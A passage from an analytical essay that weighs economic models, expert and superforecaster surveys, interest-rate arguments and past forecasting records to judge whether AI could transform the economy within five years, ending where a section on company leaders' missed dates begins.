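This result depends on the cautious assumption that AI helps research only by making the whole economy richer, so research gains no more than the average industry does. Since AI already contributes much more to AI research than to most other work, the real effect could be larger. The economists say their figure is probably a lower bound, because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. But drug trials and physical experiments would still take time, so new ideas outside computing seem unlikely to transform the economy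 by 2031.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu reached one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method follows from a simple rule about costs:

productivity gain ≈ share of all work affected × average cost saving on that work

If a bakery spends 5 per cent of its budget on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 14 per cent cheaper, its total costs fall by 0.7 per cent. Applied to a whole economy, the same percentages would raise productivity by about 0.7 per cent. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu concluded that AI would add about that much to total factor productivity over ten years, or around 0.07 percentage points a year to its growth.

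His estimate is low because he thinks that AI can't yet reliably do most of the tasks it might affect, or that those tasks aren't worth much. The version he published in 2025 is similar. Anthropic describes its modest scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 1.6 per cent by 2030, as only slightly above his estimate.

The rule can also give much larger answers. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek predicted in 2023 that AI would raise productivity by 18 per cent over ten years, according to *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). They considered a case in which AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive, which would raise overall productivity by 18 per cent if those workers produce 60 per cent of output. They also expected growth to be a percentage point higher from then on, which would nearly double output over 20 years.

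Anthropic's three scenarios show how sensitive the result is to the inputs. Its version of the rule is

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × (share of labour tasks AI can affect) × (share of those jobs done with AI) × (saving on each)

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the saving is in natural logarithms, so that 0.45 means a cost reduction of 36 per cent.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI can affect | Share done with AI | Saving on each | TFP gain by the rule | GDP compared with no AI |
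|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.30 (26 per cent) | 0.7 per cent | 1.6 per cent higher |
| Substantial | 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 0.45 (36 per cent) | 3 per cent | 8.3 per cent higher |
| Extreme | 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.80 (55 per cent) | 14 per cent | 32 per cent higher |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three between the modest and extreme scenarios, but multiplying them makes the TFP gain 20 times as large in the extreme one. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also buy more machines when machines can do more of the work. The multiplication rule is only approximate for large changes, so Anthropic solves the full model to get the GDP figures.

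The extreme scenario would probably satisfy the five-year claim. In it, GDP is growing at 15 per cent a year by 2030, fast enough to double in five years, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. But this requires AI to be doing 30 per cent of the economy's labour tasks at the start of 2030. Anthropic's starting point for mid-2026 is 1.4 per cent (10 per cent use on 14 per cent of tasks), so AI's share would have to double about every nine and a half months. Anthropic doesn't say how likely the scenario is.

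Published estimates differ in large part because they describe different kinds of AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that the low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI. Acemoglu's result is therefore a reasonable warning that a limited tool can add little to a large economy, but it is weak evidence about what a system that passed Karnofsky's wage test would do.

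### When some work still needs people

Even AI that did half of all work instantly and for free might only double output. Suppose a building firm spends half its working hours on design and paperwork and the other half on construction. If AI takes over the paperwork and the office staff become builders, the firm can put up twice as many houses. The limit on partly automated AI research applies to the whole economy too. If AI makes a share a of the necessary work instantaneous and leaves the rest alone, output per worker rises at most

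1 ÷ (1 − a)

times. That gives a twofold rise at 50 per cent and a tenfold rise at 90 per cent.

This calculation uses the same arithmetic as Acemoglu's and differs mainly in assuming that AI can do much more of the work, and much more cheaply. If AI cuts the cost of a fraction a of the work by a fraction c, and every product still needs the same mix of work, output per worker is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − ac). With a at 5 per cent and c at 14 per cent, output per worker rises by 0.7 per cent. With a at 50 per cent and c at 100 per cent, it doubles.

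The ceiling also depends on whether people can replace scarce kinds of work with abundant ones. A family that can't afford more of a carpenter's time might buy more software and online lessons instead. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when every product needs a fixed mix of work. Anthropic assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which makes the ceiling 1 ÷ (1 − a)² if labour is the only thing in short supply.

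| Share of work AI makes instantaneous | Ceiling with a fixed mix of work | Ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 75 per cent | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 100 times |

If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling, because people can keep switching to whatever AI makes cheap. Anthropic reports estimates both below and above 1, so the evidence doesn't settle how strong the bottleneck would be.

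Doubling output over five years means growth of 15 per cent a year, so a ceiling of twofold is not a good reason to reject the five-year claim. A stronger objection is that the office staff may not be able to become builders. If they can't lay bricks, the firm builds no more houses than before, only at lower cost. In American data from 2010 to 2019, only 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work. Anthropic expects switching to be harder if many people have to do it at once.

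Benjamin Jones applies the idea of bottlenecks to innovation. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise his work, physical experiments, regulators and users would still delay innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited, and AI that covers many tasks is more useful than AI that is superintelligent at a few. For example, if AI did half the work instantly, the whole job would be finished twice as fast, but if it did 90 per cent of the work only three times as fast, the job would be finished 2.5 times as fast. Recent successes in mathematics are therefore less important to the economy than gradual progress across ordinary jobs.

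Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they predict that output will be only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Yet Jones also helped develop Anthropic's scenarios, including the one in which growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how quickly AI takes over tasks.

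Pascual Restrepo's long-run model shows how human labour could stop being a bottleneck to growth. He separates essential work from "accessory" work, which the economy can grow without. If AI can do all the essential work, the limited number of workers no longer holds back growth, though people may still have jobs, perhaps in live theatre. Agrawal and colleagues report that in his model, wages tend towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

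Restrepo and the models Trammell and Korinek review therefore get dramatic results by assuming that AI will eventually do all the work that matters. Benjamin Jones and the weak-links paper focus on the period when it does only some of that work. For a forecast that ends in 2031, it is much safer to assume AI will do only some of it, particularly because some of the work is physical and even the extreme Anthropic scenario leaves out robots.

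### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger and colleagues asked people directly what very capable AI would do to the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants first said how likely they thought each of three scenarios was for AI by the end of 2030:

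- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drives taxis anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts years of research to months or days, and operates robots that can help in any home or factory.

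The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 per cent chance, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 per cent chance, and the public gave it 18.1 per cent.

The participants then forecast average annual GDP growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario came true. These are their median forecasts.

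| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 per cent | 3.3 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 3.5 per cent |
| AI experts | 2.5 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 3.0 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| Public | 2.4 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

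Every group's median forecast is far below the 30 per cent growth that some writers use to define a transformation. Under rapid AI progress, economists expected total factor productivity to grow by 2 per cent a year by 2030, about twice its recent rate. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to about 59 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

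The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, describes the economists' reasons. They often mentioned that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also pointed to shortages of chips and power, an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 per cent, since none ever has.

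The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than their medians suggest. For 2045 to 2049, they typically gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be below 1 per cent a year and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 7 per cent.

### What the economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues also tested whether people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Two economists might expect the same growth in each scenario, but disagree about AI because one thinks rapid progress is much more likely. Or they might agree on the odds of each scenario, but disagree about economics because one expects rapid progress to bring 3 per cent growth and the other expects 6 per cent.

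Economic disagreement accounted for 16.1 per cent of the total variation in the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, while disagreement about the scenarios accounted for 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. At least for the people surveyed, this result counts against Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the dispute was mainly about AI.

But the result follows partly from how little growth the economists expected AI to add. Their median growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.6 per cent with moderate progress and 3.3 per cent with rapid progress. Two economists who accepted those medians would differ by less than 0.3 percentage points in their overall growth forecasts if one gave rapid progress a 10 per cent chance, the other gave it 50 per cent, and both gave the rest to moderate progress. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that participants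 may have imagined different AI abilities when given the same scenario. Many assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than the scenario described.

The institute's account describes the economists as "leading", but only two of the 69 came from the survey's list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The survey's organisers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3 per cent finished. They adjusted the economists' answers for differences in experience and location, but they couldn't adjust for whether people with unusual views about AI were less willing to spend eight hours on a survey.

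### Whether they took rapid progress at face value

Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters, writes in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the results shocked him. He gave rapid progress a 49 per cent chance. In a parallel survey he predicted growth of 32 per cent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy more than 250 times as large. He suspects that other participants avoided a strange forecast by assuming AI would improve quickly until 2030 and then stop. He also thinks they relied too much on past growth rates and overlooked how AI could speed up its own adoption.

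Karger and colleagues lend some support to his suspicion about past growth rates. They say participants may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. The selection of AI experts may also have affected the results, since only 30 of the roughly 2,200 industry professionals on the survey's list took part. Bayesian Investor wonders whether people who had seen AI change their own work were too busy to answer.

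The survey's dates also make it hard to use for judging the five-year claim. The survey defines rapid progress by what AI can do at the end of 2030, but its early growth forecast is an average for 2025 to 2029. Most of those years come before AI would have those abilities, so the forecast of 3.3 per cent is weak evidence about growth in 2031. The later forecast begins in 2045, and participants didn't forecast growth for the years in between, when a transformation would be most likely to show.

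An economist could therefore expect an enormous boom in the 2030s and still forecast ordinary growth for the late 2040s, after firms had finished adopting AI. One participant made nearly this argument. But the forecasts of household income suggest that few of the economists expected a boom. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the median American household to earn $100,000 in 2050, after adjusting for inflation, compared with about $93,000 in their overall forecast. An economist who expected a boom would therefore have had to expect almost all of the gains to go to richer households.

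Bayesian Investor's own forecast is also hard to defend. He gave only a one-in-ten chance that growth would be below 11 per cent a year over two decades, though he admits he is confused about why so many others disagree. His criticism is more useful than his forecast. The survey shows that most economists doubt capable AI would quickly transform the economy, but it doesn't show that they have worked through what it would mean for AI to do most jobs as cheaply as people.

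### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adapt slowly. Like Convergence Analysis, they treat better models, useful products and adoption as separate stages. Better models can appear every few months, but a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

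Electricity shows why adoption can take a long time. The first factory owners to electrify often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. They gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings and managers with new ideas, so it took decades. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be at the same stage as those early factories.

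AI may spread faster than electricity did because it is software. Electricity needed wires and motors in every building, whereas a new model can reach every customer on the day of its release. Firms can also use AI to help them adopt it, for example by connecting old databases or writing instructions for staff. Existing firms may not even have to reorganise if new competitors replace them. Bayesian Investor expects AI to make it easy to create companies whose employees are mostly AIs, so that hiring would no longer limit their growth.

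Such companies could grow quickly in software, advertising or translation, where customers can switch suppliers in an afternoon. In medicine, construction or banking, a new company would still need licences, equipment and customers' trust, however capable its staff. The comparison with electricity is therefore more persuasive for these industries than for online services.

Growiec and colleagues suggest a more basic reason why AI might stop being a normal technology. As long as AI is a tool, the number of people available to use it limits its value. Once it can do every essential task alone, it replaces human thinking instead of assisting it, and in their model, labour's share of income then falls steeply. Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about later AI but right about the next few years, so their argument is a serious objection to the five-year claim even if AI eventually replaces workers.

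### The record so far

American firms are adopting AI steadily, but not extraordinarily fast. In late 2025, 18 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. Those firms employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Eight months later, the share of firms had risen to 22 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

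At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in 2031. One of the studies summarised in *forecasts of AI growth extended* assumes that productivity booms have historically begun when about half of businesses had adopted a technology, usually about 20 years after the breakthrough. A boom could therefore begin in 2031, at the end of the five years, if it depends on adoption, or in 2042 if it comes 20 years after ChatGPT's release. Adoption could also speed up, since new technologies often spread fastest in the middle of their rise. But a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little, and Anthropic estimates that only 10 per cent of the work AI can affect is done with it.

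AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's sales had passed $65 billion a year. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September, compared with just over $20 billion in 2025. Their combined sales would equal less than half a per cent of American GDP, and many of the customers are abroad. If those sales tripled every year for three more years, they would reach about $3.6 trillion, or roughly an eighth of today's American economy. Revenue on that scale would be hard to explain unless AI were doing a great deal of valuable work, but very few industries this large have kept tripling.

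The evidence on employment is harder to interpret. The AI100 panel found that employment of young Americans has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. Karger and colleagues describe an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in which wages in those occupations rose while employment of young workers fell, a pattern consistent with firms keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted generative AI. Something else, such as weaker demand, may therefore explain part of the American fall too. Another study found that the overall mix of occupations in the United States was broadly stable.

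Productivity statistics show no boom. Karger and colleagues put recent American TFP growth at 0.97 per cent a year, while the computer boom of the late 1990s arguably added about 0.65 percentage points. Anthropic's figures for mid-2026 suggest that any effect from AI would not be visible yet. With AI doing 1.4 per cent of labour tasks and saving 30 to 45 per cent on each, the rule gives a total TFP gain of only 0.25 to 0.4 per cent since 2024, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

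The best evidence on whether faster work leads to more output comes from programming, where AI is strongest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not increase correspondingly.

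One explanation is that the rest of the work is a bottleneck. If coding had been about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent, assuming everything else took as long as before. The remaining time might go to deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing what users complain about. Better agents could take over some of that work, which would narrow the gap. The lack of extra downloads may be harder to fix, because people have only so much time to try new software.

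None of this rules out a sudden change later in the decade. AI's effects on the economy are almost the same across Anthropic's scenarios until mid-2026, and nearly all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios comes after 2027. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore consistent with both. Similar figures in 2029 would be much stronger evidence against the five-year claim, because in the extreme scenario the economy is growing several times faster than normal by 2030.

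## What forecasters expect and how accurate they have been

In the two main surveys of AI experts, the median forecasts for human-level AI fall between 2042 and 2050, and experts put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2031 at about one in five or less. Experts and superforecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve, so that estimate is probably too low. Their forecasts of little economic change by 2026 have held up, but nearly everyone else expected the same.

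### The main forecasts

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. For its latest round, in December 2024, it invited 19,874 of them and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site. The results were badly out of date when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, because the researchers had answered before Anthropic released its first coding agent.

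The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month or so. In its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

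Metaculus is a website where anybody can enter a forecast. To count as "weakly general AI" in its forecasts, a single system has to pass a conversation test and a language puzzle, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. To count as the "first general AI system", it also has to pass harder tests, such as assembling a complicated model car.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own research.

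| Forecast | Collected | Who answered | Event | Date or chance | Chance by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | December 2024 | AI researchers | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent by 2042 | About 18 per cent in the 2023 round |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | AI researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50 per cent by 2098 | Under 10 per cent in the 2023 round |
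| LEAP, AGI | April–May 2026 | AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80 per cent before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Under 20 per cent |
| LEAP, AGI | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 80 per cent before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Not stated |
| LEAP, impact | April–May 2026 | AI experts | AI matters at least as much as agriculture did | 35 per cent by 2040 | Under 35 per cent |
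| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | About 1,800 users | One system passes four tests | Median August 2028 | Over 50 per cent |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | About 1,900 users | One system passes harder tests, including the model car | Median October 2032 | Probably a little under 50 per cent |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Its authors | AI codes better than the best programmers, then becomes superintelligent | Most likely in 2027 | Not stated |

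Most of the probabilities for 2031 are rough estimates based on forecasts for other dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 18 per cent by the end of 2031. The median date was five years earlier in the 2024 round, so the chance for 2031 probably rose a little too.

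LEAP's experts thought AGI had an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039, and the chance by 2031 must be lower.

The question about impact is closer to Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI, because it concerns AI's effect on society. LEAP used Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24 per cent chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Most of these experts therefore doubt that AI will transform society on this scale even by 2040, but they don't consider it remote.

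Readers can infer little about the chance by 2031 from a median of 2042 alone. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) prefers to report a range. His reanalysis of the 2023 survey gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Each researcher surveyed gave only three points, such as a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, so analysts must choose what curve to fit to them and how to combine hundreds of curves. Those choices can change the final dates considerably.

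### How wording moves the answer

The 56-year gap between AI Impacts' two medians makes little logical sense. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of the two questions, so the groups should have held similar views. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that an occupation can be thought of as one very complicated task. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the HLMI date.

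Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. One plausible explanation is that "task" suggests something short and well defined, like a benchmark problem, while "occupation" makes people picture a nurse or a plumber at work. Beliefs about slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because researchers were instructed in both questions to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

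The gap suggests that most researchers have no worked-out date in mind. Quoting only 2042 or only 2098 as "what AI researchers think" would be misleading. For the five-year claim, answers to the two questions in the 2023 survey imply a chance between a few per cent and nearly 20 per cent, and neither wording is clearly better.

Changes in the definition of HLMI also make it hard to compare surveys over time. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for HLMI, which it defined as typical human performance in most professions. Researchers today give a similar date, but for a definition that is much harder to meet.

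LEAP also had trouble with wording. Its first round described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. Early accounts misreported the 23 per cent figure for the rapid scenario as the chance experts gave it of happening. These are different measures, because an expert who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most of the panel would not. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

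Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints. Of these, 52.4 per cent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. More than a fifth said AGI already exists, so participants may have had different systems in mind. The poll fits the view that doubts about current methods are common, but it is too small to measure how common they are.

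### Base rates

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the chance of AGI without judging how close current systems are. His 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" started from the fact that people had been trying since about 1956 without success. If researchers make one attempt a year and have failed n times, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

1 ÷ (n + 1/p)

where p is the chance someone would have given the first attempt. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious research goals and chose 1 in 300 as a central value for p. After 70 failed years, the formula gives a chance of about 1.3 per cent for the five years from 2027 to 2031. With a p of 1 in 100, the chance is 2.9 per cent. Starting from even odds, as the mathematician Laplace's original rule does, gives 6.6 per cent.

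Counting years does not account for how much more work now goes into AI. Davidson therefore also measured attempts by growth in research effort or computing power. On those measures, five years of very rapid growth can contain as many attempts as several earlier decades. He combined the methods and gave AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent.

The method is useful for correcting someone who starts out nearly certain. But it excludes by design the most relevant evidence, such as agents that can translate half a million lines of code. It would have produced similar results in 2026 if language models had never worked. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust, so a forecast of 30 per cent by 2031 doesn't contradict it if there is enough evidence to justify the difference.

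### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked at financial markets instead. In 2023 they argued that long-term interest rates would already be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In both cases borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

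real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven spending × expected growth)

If impatience is 1 per cent and the aversion factor is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent a year implies a real interest rate of 3 per cent, while expected growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent. Actual rates were far lower, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

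This is decent evidence that investors weren't confident of a transformation, but much weaker evidence about whether they thought one was possible. In the same model, if growth were 2 per cent for five years and then certain to jump to 30 per cent for the next five, the yearly interest rate on a ten-year bond would be about 12 percentage points higher than if growth stayed at 2 per cent. A 50 per cent chance of the jump would raise the rate by 4.3 points, and a 10 per cent chance by only 0.7. A change in government borrowing could easily hide a rise that small.

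Workers who expect AI to take their wages may also save more, which would push rates down. And an investor who thinks the bond market is wrong may have to wait years for others to agree, and by the time she profits she may already be rich or have no use for money. Chow and his colleagues could fairly reply that large investors have strong reasons to think about growth, and that anyone certain of a boom could borrow now and enjoy the money. Their argument is a useful challenge to people who claim near-certainty, but it is hard to tell a 2 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one by looking at the bond market.

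### Early predictions that failed

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. All three knew the field as well as anyone, but their forecasts were wrong by decades.

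In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' predictions were not very different from other people's. Many forecasters seem to have chosen a date close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to hold them to it soon.

The five-year claim is easier to prove wrong than Simon's and has better evidence. Simon extrapolated from a few programs that solved logic problems, without a measured trend like METR's. But he probably also thought his evidence was much better than what came before, so the early failures are still a reason for caution.

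Some old forecasts could still prove right. Ray Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that machines would match people by 2029, and in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Both relied mainly on the growth of computing power. Their dates look much more plausible now than they did then, though when enough people make predictions, a few will look good by luck.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

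In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Even so, about half of his own forecasts were too low. The table also includes forecasts he checked from other groups.

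| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026, 97 per cent in 2030 | 40 per cent at the end of 2025, 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming) | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | Most LEAP forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
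| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| A famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate, assuming OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations stands. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

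He thinks he went wrong partly by assuming progress would be linear. If a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, adding 2 points a year gives 10 per cent after three more years, while doubling it each year gives 32 per cent. He also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, asked in late 2025, expected the best LiveCodeBench score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. But the problems change from quarter to quarter, and that score meant solving 5 of 15. Earlier models had solved 3 of the same 15 between them, so AI had improved less than the score suggested.

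Todd's results are also not independent, because faster progress in reasoning and coding raised several of the scores and probably much of the revenue too. Six low forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence of a general bias than six independent ones would be, and they cover only about 18 months.

An older tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to predict AI scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups' predictions were too low, and that the superforecasters were further off. Superforecasters have earned their reputation largely on political questions, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy, but that assumption has worked badly for AI benchmarks.

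Not every group underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in another survey were about right on FrontierMath and a test of AI research, fairly close on two other tests, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI suspects that some participants judged Cybench by how hard it seemed instead of extending the existing trend. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* agrees that these forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but says they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

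Experts may still be underestimating progress. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes in March, the task length would reach eight hours in September 2026 if it doubled every four months, and around the end of the year if it doubled every seven. It would take until 2030 only if progress slowed sharply.

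AI researchers have also been predicting earlier dates. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters took all the evidence into account, they should revise their dates later about as often as earlier. A run of earlier dates suggests that they tend to underreact to progress. But each survey used a different sample of people, and the next revision may not be earlier.

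In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered the impact question in both 2025 and 2026. The experts' average rating for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level either way, despite a year of remarkable progress in AI.

### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

*AI 2027* was an unusually aggressive forecast, and so far it has been one of the most accurate. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, according to Todd. The scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn, with its largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

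In the story, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. If events continued at 70 to 90 per cent of that speed, AI would reach the programming milestone between mid-2027 and the start of 2028, and superintelligence between spring 2028 and early 2029. Even the latest of these dates would leave the economy at least two and a half years to respond by the end of 2031.

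But that calculation assumes a constant delay, and the later part of the scenario is much more speculative than the part the AI Futures Project has graded. The events up to late 2026 mostly required existing trends to continue, while those of 2027 require AI research to speed itself up enormously, which depends on the feedback loop and on how far experiments limit it. The project also graded its own scenario, and some events are easier to match with reality than others.

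AI 2027 presented its scenario as the single most likely path and never gave 2027 as the median date. For events that could be delayed for many reasons, the most likely year usually comes before the median. A forecaster might think 2027 more likely than any other year and still give a 70 per cent chance that the event will happen later.

Metaculus users' forecasts on two questions about general AI have moved in opposite directions. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the February medians as February 2028 for weakly general AI and July 2033 for general AI. By July, Metaculus's list showed August 2028 and October 2032. Changes in AI itself can't easily explain why the date for the easier test moved six months later while the date for the harder one moved nine months earlier. The conditions for weakly general AI come from an earlier period of research, so its date may now depend as much on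 whether someone runs the tests as on progress in AI.

### Dates that company leaders missed

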